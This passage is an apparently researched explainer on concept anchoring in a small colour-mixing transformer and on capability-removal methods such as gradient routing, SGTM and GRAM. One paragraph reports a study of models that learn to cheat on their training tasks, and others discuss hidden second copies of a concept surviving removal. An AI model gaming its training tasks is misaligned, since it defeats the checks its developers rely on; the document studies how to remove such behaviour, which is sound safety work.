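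h ← Norm(h + α (h_block − h))

The step size α is learned separately for each dimension. If h is (1, 0), the block's output is (0, 1) and α is 0.2 in both dimensions, the sum is (0.8, 0.2), which rescales to (0.97, 0.24). Each layer takes two such steps, one for attention and one for the MLP.

Fraser first tried his simplified version on ordinary text at several widths and depths. It performed well after some bug fixes, so the design at least isn't limited to toy data.

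### Choosing the vocabulary

Claude ran the project's experiments and drafted the reports, which made the work fast, though Fraser spent a long time editing the drafts. The first four experiments had no anchor and tested only the language. (Their numbers start again from 2.1.1 and have nothing to do with the autoencoder notebooks.)

Experiment 2.1.1 used both colour names and hex codes, spelled out character by character, in models of six sizes. The larger models learned to mix colours, but they could not answer new equations with a name. In 2.1.2, Fraser added lines such as "#f00 = red" to teach the models to turn codes into names, but this didn't help. He first thought the hex codes were confusing the model, then decided there were probably too few named colours for it to answer with.

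Experiment 2.1.2 also suggested a more basic problem, which is that the model may never represent the mixed colour as a whole, leaving little to anchor. Linear probes, which are linear predictors trained on the activations, showed that the model worked out each hex digit just before writing it, first for red, then green, then blue.

In 2.1.3, Fraser therefore replaced the hex codes with a single token for each colour. He tried grids of 27, 64, 216 and 4,096 colours, which have 3, 4, 6 and 16 levels per channel. With 216 colours the model was almost perfect on equations it had not seen.

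He wasn't satisfied with this test of a transformer, because a probe could already find the colours in the embeddings, before the first layer. In 2.1.4 he gave each colour a random but fixed spelling, so that a line read "vsqv + tefq = mnih". With 216 colours, the models learned this well too, and a probe could recover the answer's red, green and blue values at the final layer. With 27 colours, they failed on unseen equations, and Fraser concluded that a grid that coarse can't express the mixtures. If mixing is averaging, the mean of 0 and ½ is ¼, and with 27 colours, which have three levels per channel, the nearest level is a quarter of the full range away. With 216 colours, which have six levels per channel, an average is never more than a tenth of the range from a level.

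The anchored experiments seem to have gone back to one token per colour; Experiment 2.1.5, which used mixed vocabularies, had no anchor. Using one token per colour makes anchoring easier at the first stage of the network. Embeddings are a lookup table with a row for each token, so training can put red on an axis by changing one row. If red were written as "vsqv", the model would have to combine four letters into a representation of red before it could place that representation on an axis. Anchoring a concept in language will usually be more like this multi-token case.

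### A colour cube learned from tokens

Fraser looked for colour in the unanchored model by training a linear probe on 215 of the colours and using it to predict the red, green and blue values of the one left out. He repeated this for each of the 216 colours. The predictions were close enough to the true values to form a recognisable cube, although the model's only information about colour was which tokens follow which.

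The equations can account for this. If a token is the answer to A + B, putting its vector roughly midway between those of A and B is a simple way to get the equation right. Thousands of such equations largely fix the arrangement of the vectors. Shifting, rotating or stretching the whole arrangement still keeps midpoints as midpoints, but a linear probe can undo those changes.

However, the equations can't determine which colour is red, because they all still hold if the red and green values of every colour are swapped. The probe gets the colour names from its own training data. An anchor likewise needs labels, because nothing in the task distinguishes the red corner of the cube from the green one.

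In the unanchored models, every colour was nearly perpendicular to each of the 64 axes, as random directions in that many dimensions would be. Fraser sees this as good news because it means dimension 1 is nearly free and the model should have plenty of room to arrange everything else.

### One label for a whole equation

In the autoencoder, each label belonged to one colour. People who label text are more likely to mark a whole post as containing a lie than to pick out the words that form the lie. Fraser imitates this by labelling whole equations instead of tokens. In the first anchored experiments, the first operand (the colour before the plus sign) determined the chance that an equation got the label "red", which was 8% for pure red and smaller for similar colours.

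About 0.12% of training lines got a label. Pure red got 31% of the labels, and the ten reddest colours together got 85%. The autoencoder's labelling formula gives the same three numbers for a grid of 216 colours if it is applied only to the first operand. In the autoencoder, which used a finer grid with more near-reds, pure red got less than a fifth of the labels.

A label on "red + blue = purple" therefore shows that red is present, but not where. Fraser first tried a weak pull on every token, as Fraser and Wielopolski had proposed for language.

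### Pulling on every position

Before running each anchored experiment, Fraser recorded its method, hypotheses and pass conditions in the project's Git repository. Several hypotheses failed, and he used those failures to design the next experiment. This procedure is stricter than the one used for the autoencoder results, which came from the most selective of 60 runs.

Experiment 2.1.6 averaged the anchor term over all positions in each labelled equation. Fraser deliberately left out the repulsive terms. Probing showed that red was where he wanted it in the residual stream, but all the other colours had also moved toward the anchor.

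The labels make this drift likely. The second operand of a labelled equation can be any of the 216 colours, so every colour is sometimes pulled toward dimension 1, and so are the plus and equals signs. Without repulsion, only the task can push them back, and the model can mix colours accurately even if all of them lean toward that dimension.

Attention made it worse. When the first operand was red, the activations at all the other positions also pointed toward the anchor. The model can lower the anchor loss by copying a signal that red is present into the rest of the line.

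Experiment 2.1.7 tested two remedies, alone and together. One brought back the anti-subspace term, which penalises any component along dimension 1 in every equation, labelled or not. The other limited the anchor's pull to the first operand. Both helped, but limiting the pull worked better, and using both gave some further improvement. However, limiting the pull requires knowing which token holds the concept, and labels for ordinary text rarely include that.

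**Experiment 2.1.8** varied the strength of the repulsion and when it faded. Keeping the repulsion strong for longer stopped the drift while preserving the gap between red and the other colours, which no earlier setting had done. It was unclear whether colours between red and non-red had sensible intermediate alignments.

### Letting the distances choose the token

Fraser then replaced the average over positions with mellowmax, a function that Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed for a different purpose. For n numbers x₁ to x_n it is

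mm_ω(x) = (1/ω) ln[(1/n) Σ_i exp(ω x_i)]

As ω approaches zero, the result approaches the ordinary average. For large positive ω it approaches the maximum, and for large negative ω the minimum. Fraser uses it as a soft minimum, with negative ω. Each x is the anchor loss at one position, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity to the anchor.

The gradient is what matters for training. Asadi and Littman show that the derivative with respect to x_i is

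w_i = exp(ω x_i) / Σ_j exp(ω x_j)

These weights add up to 1, and each is the share of the pull that its position receives. Suppose the distances for "red", "+", "blue" and "=" are 0.2, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. The values of ω below are illustrative.

| ω | Pooled loss | Share for "red" | "+" | "blue" | "=" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
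| −5 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| −20 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For ω = −5, the four exponentials are 0.368, 0.011, 0.007 and 0.004. Their mean is 0.097. Dividing its logarithm, −2.33, by −5 gives 0.47. Nearly all of the pull acts on the position already closest to the anchor.

No position is close to the anchor at the start of training, so the repulsion is probably what first separates red from the other tokens, at least in the embeddings. The embedding for red is pulled toward the anchor in 8% of the equations that begin with red. The embedding for "+" appears in every equation but is pulled in only 0.12% of them, while the anti-subspace term pushes on both embeddings every time they appear. Even after allowing for the equations in which red comes second, red gets over 30 times as much pull per push as "+". Once red is slightly closer to the anchor, mellowmax gives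 it a larger share of the pull.

The argument is weaker in later layers, where the vector for "+" can already depend on the first operand.

### Experiments with pooling

Experiment 2.1.9 confirmed that pooling could find the token. In the embeddings, the pull toward the anchor was concentrated on the first operand, although the loss did not specify that position. Non-red colours ended up roughly as far from the anchor as in the unanchored models, and the intermediate alignments improved. When the first operand was red, most of the alignment was at that position instead of spread over the line. Fraser is unsure whether that is ideal in the deeper layers. The model predicts the answer at the equals sign, so some information about red has to reach that position eventually.

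Only the softest pooling setting gave graded alignments in every run. A harder setting may make a chance difference in the positions' starting distances permanent. If the distances start at 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, the closest position gets 39% of the pull at ω = −5 but 99% at ω = −50, even if it has nothing to do with red.

Experiment 2.1.10 let either operand trigger the label, so the right position changed from line to line. Pooling still concentrated the pull on the red operand, and red stood out from the other colours as clearly as in a comparison model whose loss pulled on the correct operand by design. Of the six results, this is the most encouraging for language, because a concept can appear anywhere in a passage. But an equation is very short, and in a paragraph of 200 tokens, soft pooling would leave much more of the pull on the wrong ones. If the right token had a distance of 0.2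 and the other 199 had distances of 1.0, the right token would get only about 22% of the pull at ω = −5.

In **Experiment 2.1.11**, Fraser checked which parts of the recipe were necessary, since he had carried over some of the settings from the autoencoder. He replaced the schedules with constant weights, cut the number of training epochs, and then searched over the anchor weight, the softness of the pooling and the total amount of repulsion. The anchor worked with a constant weight, and half as many epochs were enough. The repulsion still needed its schedule, because a constant weight with the same total over training lost the graded alignments.

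The formulas suggest a reason. Suppose the anchor and the repulsion have constant weights a and s. The calculation that gave pure red an alignment of 0.04 a/s in the autoencoder then gives a colour with a chance p of a label an alignment of p a / (2s), capped at 1. Below that cap, alignment is proportional to the chance of a label, which varies with the eighth power of redness. The table compares these alignments with the similarity measure from the autoencoder paper, using weights at which pure red only just reaches the anchor.

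| Colour (r, g, b) | Chance of a label | Alignment with constant weights | Similarity to red |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 8% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (1, 0.2, 0) | 3.4% | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| (1, 0.4, 0) | 1.3% | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| (1, 0.6, 0) | 0.5% | 0.06 | 0.60 |

Orange would end up almost as far from the anchor as blue. Training on the task counteracts this, because the model needs similar colours to have similar vectors. If the repulsion fades before training ends, the remaining training can move the oranges back toward red. This mechanism is a guess. One could test it by keeping the repulsion constant and flattening the label probabilities, which should restore some of the grading.

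### The cost in accuracy

Every anchored version's accuracy was within 0.02 of the unanchored model's, counting only exact colour matches as correct. Fraser also strengthened the extra terms until accuracy began to fall, and the main experiments use strengths well below that point.

This is good evidence that anchoring doesn't disrupt colour mixing in general, but weaker evidence that it doesn't disrupt mixing with red. If both operands are drawn evenly from the 216 colours, only 431 of the 46,656 pairs (0.9%) include pure red. A model could get all of those wrong and still be within 0.02 of the baseline. That seems unlikely, because linear probes still decoded the colour cube from the anchored models about as well as before, though Fraser calls the comparison noisy. Accuracy on the red equations alone would settle the question, and he will need that figure anyway to judge whether suppression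 works.

### How it compares with the autoencoder

| | Colour autoencoder | Colour-mixing transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the anchored vector | 4 or 5 | 64 |
| Where the anchor acts | One layer | The whole residual stream |
| A label covers | One colour | A whole equation |
| Share of examples with a label | 0.09% | 0.12% |
| Red reaches the anchor | Yes | Yes |
| Alignment falls off with redness | Yes | Yes, but more abruptly |
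| Anti-subspace term | Needed only for weight ablation | Needed to stop other colours drifting |
| Schedule for the anchor | Used throughout | Unnecessary |
| Schedule for the repulsion | Used | Necessary |
| Suppression and weight ablation | Selective | Untested |

The tolerance of noisy labels only partly carried over to the transformer. Like the autoencoder, the transformer tolerated labels that missed 92% of pure reds and were sometimes applied to oranges. It did not tolerate a pull at the wrong positions until Fraser added pooling, so the original plan of a weak pull on every token was not enough.

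The transformer itself may not have made repulsion necessary. The anchored autoencoder had a separation term, which pushed all pairs of codes apart, while the transformer used only the anchor and anti-subspace terms. In Experiment 2.1.6, only the task stopped the colours from bunching up around the anchor. Rerunning the experiment with the separation term would show whether the drift comes from the architecture and its coarser labels or from the missing term.

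The need for anti-subspace also makes concealment more of a worry, because this term penalises red for lying on its own axis. In the autoencoder, suppression worked without anti-subspace, so one could avoid the problem by settling for suppression. The transformer recipe always includes the term, keeps it strong for longer, and applies it to a network with far more room for a second copy of red.

Fraser scored the alignments against a target curve based on the effect of suppression in the autoencoder, but the measured alignments look more like a sigmoid, with non-reds near zero and a steep rise close to red. He didn't pursue the mismatch because he thought what matters is how well the concept can be steered. But the mismatch affects how to read a later suppression test. Even if the damage grows with the square of the alignment, as the geometry predicts, it would not grow with the square of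 visible redness. A researcher would have to plot the damage against the measured alignments to find out whether the autoencoder's law had carried over.

### Interventions not yet reported

Fraser had not tried suppression or weight ablation on the transformer when he reported these results. He describes two further stages on the *SCA2* project page. In the first, he plans to anchor an operation such as addition instead of an attribute such as redness, compare different layers, and test whether suppression scales as it did in the autoencoders. In the second, a verification task, the model will mark completed equations such as "red + blue = purple" as true or false. He does not appear to have published results on anchored operations, suppression or verification by early December 2026.

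He expects suppression to reduce accuracy to near-random levels on equations that involve red and to leave accuracy on the others unchanged. Near-random accuracy should be higher than one in 216, because the model can still use the other operand. If that operand is pure blue, the answer has at most about half the full amount of red and green, and at least about half the full amount of blue. That leaves roughly 27 colours, so guessing among them would be right about 4% of the time.

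Suppression may also behave differently here than in the autoencoder, where the shortened code went straight to the decoder. If the simplified model keeps nGPT's update rule, the next block rescales the vector. For a red with an alignment of 0.98, removing the red part leaves a vector of length 0.2. With a step size of 0.2, the update shrinks that vector to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and adds block output of length 0.2. The block then contributes more than half of the result, compared with a fifth normally, so the outcome would depend heavily on what the block computes. Rescaling caused similar trouble for weight ablation in the autoencoder, and suppression here might need the same remedy, redirecting the removed part to a chosen target.

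The verification task is meant as a small analogue of recognising a harmful behaviour without being able to produce it. Fraser wants to know whether suppression can stop the model from completing red equations while leaving it able to check them. The obvious way to check an equation is to mix the two colours and compare the result with the given answer, which requires red as much as completion does. Suppression would leave verification intact only if the model had learned some other way to check, or if Fraser could limit the intervention to layers or positions that verification doesn't use. Completion and verification accuracy will also need different baselines, since guessing true or false is right half the time if the two are equally common.

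Once these tests are running, Fraser would like to compare SCA with gradient routing and with steering through SAE features. An SAE trained on the unanchored colour model would have to find red among the 64 dimensions by itself. Both methods could then be scored on the same equations.

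## Whether removing a direction removes the concept

Suppression and weight ablation both delete a direction. They delete the concept as well only if four things are true:

- Everything the network knows about the concept passes through that direction.
- Nothing else depends on the direction.
- Later layers can't rebuild the concept from what is left.
- Further training doesn't easily restore it.

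In a transformer, a concept can survive the removal of a direction in many more ways than it can in the colour autoencoder. Most of the evidence about these ways comes from methods other than SCA.

### Copies that a search can miss

The completeness problem is that a search after training can't show that it has found every feature. When researchers stop finding features, either none are left or their tools can't detect the rest. According to the *SCA2* project page, no method applied after training can rule out leftover copies.

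An SAE may not find every direction a model uses for a concept. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) compares SAEs that differ only in their random seed. With about 131,000 features on one MLP in Llama 3 8B, the SAEs shared only 30% of their features. Searching one SAE for every feature related to horses therefore gives only one of many possible lists. This doesn't prove that the host model has extra copies of the concept, since two SAEs can divide up the same activations differently. But finding no more horse features in one SAE is only weak evidence that the model has no other representation of horses.

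Binding a concept to a slot avoids the search for it, but other features can still carry information about the concept after that slot is removed, as happened in G-SAE.

The project page's claim is still too strong. Researchers can delete the features they found and train a new classifier to detect the concept in the remaining activations. If it does no better than chance, those activations contain no copy of the concept that this type of classifier can detect, at least in the layer, positions and data tested. The test could miss rare forms of the concept, but this is also true for an anchored model.

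An anchored model still needs to be tested for whether removing the direction removes the concept, because the anchor term pulls labelled examples toward one place but doesn't penalise a second copy of the concept elsewhere. Fixing the length of each vector at 1 helps a little, because the closer a vector is to its anchor, the less length it has left for a copy. An orange with an alignment of 0.5 has a length of 0.87 left for everything else, while a pure red with an alignment of 0.98 has only 0.2. Even then, a later layer could amplify a short copy.

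The limit also applies to one vector at a time. Pooling concentrates the pull on one position, so Fraser's transformer can store information about red at the equals sign, in another direction, with little effect on the anchor loss.

### Two vocabularies for the same colours

Experiment 2.1.5, which Fraser describes in an update on Manifund, is a hard case for anchoring. He trained a transformer without an anchor on equations with named colours and equations with hex codes, but never put both in the same equation. The model learned both tasks well. Probes at every depth showed that it handled a named colour as a single concept, but represented and computed a hex colour one channel at a time.

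Fraser also trained a variant on equations that combined named colours with hex colours. The model learned to mix them, but their representations stayed separate. So even if a model can translate between "red" and "#f00", one direction may not represent both.

If somebody anchored red in this model using labels on the named equations only, suppressing the anchor would probably leave the model able to mix "#f00". Labelling both vocabularies might not help. The anchor loss would pull some position in a hex equation toward the red direction, but the model has no vector there for the whole colour. The model could lower the loss by adding a marker for "this line contains red" that it doesn't use for mixing. Probes would then find red on its anchor and accuracy would be normal, but deleting the direction would have no effect on hex colours. Fraser's published results on anchored transformers consist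 of probes and accuracy, which could not reveal such a marker.

Larger models can have the same problem. In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, Howe and Wingate (2026) trained models with 1.1 million to about 1 billion parameters on web text written in up to eight copies of the vocabulary. The word "apple" had a different token in each copy, but the copies were otherwise statistically identical. The models learned the copies largely separately, even though they could have used the same internal machinery for all of them. With eight copies, a model with 42 million parameters needed five times as many training steps to reach the same loss. The extra steps were unnecessary when every copy of a word started training with the same embedding, which shows that sharing was possible.

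Howe and Wingate then added passages that gave the same text in two vocabularies. The models quickly learned to translate almost perfectly, but for most of the numbers of copies they tried, this didn't help the models share anything else. The result was much like that of Fraser's variant.

They also tried a method closer to anchoring, adding a loss term that pulled together the middle-layer activations for the same text in different vocabularies. Pulling activations together does not reliably merge the computations behind them. The added term gave no benefit with two copies. With four it closed about 26% of the gap to a model with a single vocabulary, and with six or eight it closed more than 80%.

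Their set-up is deliberately extreme, since real languages share some words and names. When they trained models on real languages, they found partial sharing. A safety concept might fall in between, because people can describe the same deception in plain English, in euphemisms or in code, which have few tokens in common.

### What else depends on the direction

An anchored direction can carry information besides the concept, which is why ablation damaged cyan until Fraser added repulsive terms. Named features often respond to more than their names suggest. AlignSAE's decorrelation term discourages other features from rising and falling with a slot, but it doesn't keep their directions apart, so pushing activations along one direction can still affect another.

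Better training can fix an accidental overlap like cyan's, but not one that comes from the concepts themselves, as when orange depends on red. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) points out that much of the knowledge needed for biological weapons is ordinary biology, so removing a dangerous capability may unavoidably damage a useful one.

### How later layers can bring a concept back

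If an intervention suppresses red only at the equals sign in "red + blue =", after layer 2, attention in layer 3 can copy the information back from the vector at "red". To prevent this, the intervention also has to suppress red at the token "red", before attention copies that information to other positions.

Information in the residual stream can bypass a single layer. Suppose earlier layers have written 3 units along the red direction and layer 3 adds 1 more. Deleting layer 3's output removes only 1 of the 4 units. Deleting the direction from the stream removes all 4 at that point, but a later MLP may recompute red from other information still in the stream, such as the digits of a hex code.

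Fraser and Wielopolski cite a 2019 paper by Meyes and colleagues for "compensatory masquerade", in which a network works around an ablated part. A part may therefore be important even if removing it does little damage. For example, two layers might hold the same information, so that removing either one does no damage but removing both does a lot.

Poduval and colleagues have a measure that could reveal such backups:

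overinteraction = damage from changing all the layers together − sum of the damage from changing each layer alone

If two layers are perfect backups for each other, removal at either one alone causes 0 damage and removal at both causes 1, so the result is 1 − (0 + 0) = 1. If the layers instead pass the same information along in sequence, removal at either one causes all the damage, so the result is 1 − (1 + 1) = −1.

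When Poduval and colleagues replaced the activations at four layers of Pythia-1.4B with ordinary SAE reconstructions, overinteraction was strongly negative. The losses at different layers overlapped, whereas backups would produce the opposite effect. This doesn't rule out backups for a single concept, because the team replaced whole activations with approximate copies rather than deleting anything specific. But it shows that tests on one layer don't reliably predict the effect of changing several.

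ReSAE is designed to reduce the overlap. It predicts each chosen layer's activation from the previous chosen layer with a linear map plus a constant, then trains an SAE only on what the prediction misses. On Gemma 2 9B, replacing four to seven layers raised the model's cross-entropy loss by 1.59 to 2.37 with ordinary SAEs and by 0.74 to 1.09 with ReSAEs. If these figures are in nats, the usual unit, perplexity grew by a factor of 5 to 11 with ordinary SAEs and 2 to 3 with ReSAEs. The damage was still large with ReSAEs, and on Pythia, ordinary SAEs did better when very few features were active.

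Removing a concept in more layers can also make the removal less selective. In one test on Pythia, the team deleted features for an irrelevant attribute and checked whether a classifier stopped relying on it without losing the information it needed. They deleted either a fixed number of features in total or that number in each of four layers. Deleting that number in each layer scored lower in all eight comparisons, and six of those scores were below zero, which is worse than deleting nothing. It also removed four times as many features, so the number of layers may not be the only cause. ReSAEs scored lower than ordinary SAEs in every version of this test.

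Anchoring has a practical advantage over named and bound features, which need a separate SAE for each layer. Fraser's transformer uses the same red direction throughout the residual stream, so one could subtract it at every layer and position without training any SAEs. This would stop later layers from restoring red along that direction, but they could still use a copy of red stored along other directions.

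### Gradient routing

Cloud and colleagues approach the problem through the weights. Gradient routing controls which weights can learn from which examples, so that a capability ends up in a part of the network that developers can delete. In its simplest form it works as follows:

1. Reserve some weights for the capability, such as a group of neurons in each MLP.
2. Run each training example through the network and calculate the loss as usual.
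3. Calculate the gradient, which gives the change to each weight that would lower the loss. If the example has the capability's label, multiply the gradient by 1 for reserved weights and by 0 for all others.
4. Update the weights. Labelled examples change only the reserved ones, while unlabelled examples can change everything.
5. After training, set the reserved weights to zero.

The update for a weight w is

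w ← w − η m ∂L/∂w

where η is the learning rate and m is the mask. With η = 0.1 and a gradient of 2, a labelled example moves a reserved weight by 0.2 and any other weight by 0.

Cloud and colleagues first tried the idea in an autoencoder for handwritten digits. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of a 32-number code and 5 to 9 to the other half, with a penalty that favoured small codes. They then trained a new decoder on the second half alone, using all ten digits. For 0 to 4 it produced nearly the same blurred output every time, so the second half contained little information about those digits. This method tests directly for second copies of a concept, and it would be easy to apply to the isolated colour network by training a new decoder on the four dimensions that remain after red is removed.

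Another of their experiments comes close to anchoring a concept in a language model. They trained a model with 303 million parameters on web text and, wherever the next token was "California", let gradients through only one dimension of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. The output tokens most aligned with that dimension were forms of "California", followed by Oregon, Colorado and Texas, with Sacramento also near the top. None of these other names had a label. Adding a single number to that dimension made the model write about California. They tested removal separately, on groups of neurons.

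The spread from "California" to "Sacramento" is an example of absorption, which is unrelated to feature absorption in SAEs. Labelled examples create useful features in the reserved region. These features also reduce the error on related unlabelled examples, so the rest of the network has less to correct and is less likely to learn the same thing. If this is right, it explains why a second copy might not form even when labels are incomplete. SCA could benefit from the same effect, since unlabelled reds can use the red axis once it exists.

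### Removing capabilities from language models

In their main test of removal, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 28 million parameters on children's stories and tried to remove the subject of forests and trees. When some of the stories on that subject had no label, gradient routing removed it better than data filtering, which trains a model from scratch without the labelled stories. With complete labels, filtering was more robust to retraining. Gradient routing also made the model worse at other stories, and this damage grew as they routed more data.

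They then routed 20 words related to virology in a model with 700 million parameters. Deleting the reserved neurons at first raised the loss more on ordinary web text (by 1.94) than on biology text (by 1.69). After brief training to repair the model and a little retraining on biology, the increases were 0.03 on web text and 0.18 on biology text. The deletion was selective only after this repair, and its remaining effect on biology was modest.

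*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version called SGTM that needs less repair. SGTM switches off the reserved weights while processing examples confidently labelled as unrelated to the target, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. It also masks the gradients of the weights themselves. Cloud and colleagues had earlier masked gradients as they passed back through activations, which let some unreserved weights learn from labelled examples.

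The team trained models on stories in English and Spanish, then removed Spanish from the models to measure how much unlabelled material had still leaked into the rest of the network. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After removal, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, though these are very small models.

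They also removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. At the same level of general knowledge, SGTM removed more biology than filtering did, but it took about 5–6% more compute than ordinary training to reach that level.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) used a separate removable module for each of several subjects, including virology and cybersecurity. Their method, GRAM, produced results close to those of data filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, although they trained only one model per method at 2 billion and above. GRAM also needs only one training run, whereas filtering needs a separate run for each combination of subjects.

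A removed subject's score is the fraction of normal training at which an ordinary model would reach the same loss, so lower is better. With labels on only half the data, GRAM scored 0.60, which is clearly better than filtering's 0.85 but still far from zero. Some of the remaining score probably comes from general language ability, which helps a model predict text on any subject.

Two other projects extended the approach in 2026. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to models that learn to cheat on their training tasks. In the main test, on an 8-billion-parameter model, removing the reserved weights cut cheating to nearly zero, even though the monitor could detect only one type of cheating. A fine-tuning version gave a similar result on a 32-billion-parameter model. *LACUNA* (2026) uses masks to put personal information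 in known weights of language models with up to 7 billion parameters. This gives the completeness problem a known answer, so researchers can check whether unlearning methods target the right weights.

### Resistance to retraining

Shilov and colleagues retrained their Wikipedia models on data that included biology and counted the steps until biology loss returned to normal. The SGTM model took 350 steps, the same as a model trained on strictly filtered data. A model treated with RMU, a standard unlearning method applied after training, took 50 steps. Roland and colleagues found that GRAM resisted retraining about as well as filtering and much better than unlearning after training. Both results suggest that methods applied after training often hide knowledge without removing it.

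Roland and colleagues tested this resistance with a small, fixed amount of retraining, and they expect that more would partly restore a subject even in a filtered model. Users can also supply the missing information in a prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to be as vulnerable to this as filtering is.

Fraser and Wielopolski say SCA's ablation may leave traces that could help someone recover the concept, but they didn't test retraining. In the colour network, ablation sets to zero both the weights that write red's dimension and the weights that read it. The gradient for the writing weights is proportional to the reading weights, and the gradient for the reading weights is proportional to what the writing weights produce. Both gradients are therefore zero, so the equations predict that ordinary retraining would have to relearn red in the other dimensions. A small experiment could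 count the training steps this takes and compare them with the number needed by a network that never saw red.

In a transformer, a concept removed with SCA may be easier to restore than one removed with gradient routing. Deleting a direction cuts the connection that carries the concept but leaves most of the weights that compute it. Retraining might only need to reconnect those weights, whereas after gradient routing the model has to relearn what the deleted weights did.

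### How SCA and gradient routing compare

| | SCA | Gradient routing |
|---|---|---|
| What training controls | Where activations for the concept point | Which weights learn from labelled examples |
| Means of control | Extra loss terms | Masks on gradients |
| What removal deletes | A direction or dimension | A group of weights |
| Missing labels | 92% of pure reds, at random | Half the data in GRAM's test; also whole types of example |
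| Available before removal | Each input's alignment with the direction | No comparable formula |
| Largest model with a removal test | Autoencoder with 408 parameters | Language model with 32 billion parameters |
| Resistance to retraining | Untested | Close to filtering in SGTM and GRAM |

*Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* acknowledges that SCA and gradient routing are closely related and says they differ mainly in mechanism. On Manifund, Fraser also argues that researchers can calculate limits on SCA's side effects in advance, but have to measure the side effects of gradient routing. Even if SCA had such limits, the practical advantage would be small, because a lab can delete the reserved weights in a copy of its model and measure the damage before release. SCA's alignments might be more useful while a model is running, as a warning that an input depends on the removed concept,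 but Cloud and colleagues suggest monitoring activity in the reserved region for a similar purpose.

The evidence on labels favours gradient routing more clearly. SCA has worked with a much smaller share of labels, but its labels were missing at random, and the unlabelled reds were identical to the labelled ones. Gradient routing has also worked when whole types of example were unlabelled, as with Sacramento and the undetected forms of cheating.

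Fraser's colour equations could provide a fair comparison if the labels covered "red" but never "#f00". Absorption would help only if the model used some of the same features for the colour name and the hex code, and Experiment 2.1.5 suggests that it might not. If it doesn't, both methods could remove the named colour and leave the hex code working.
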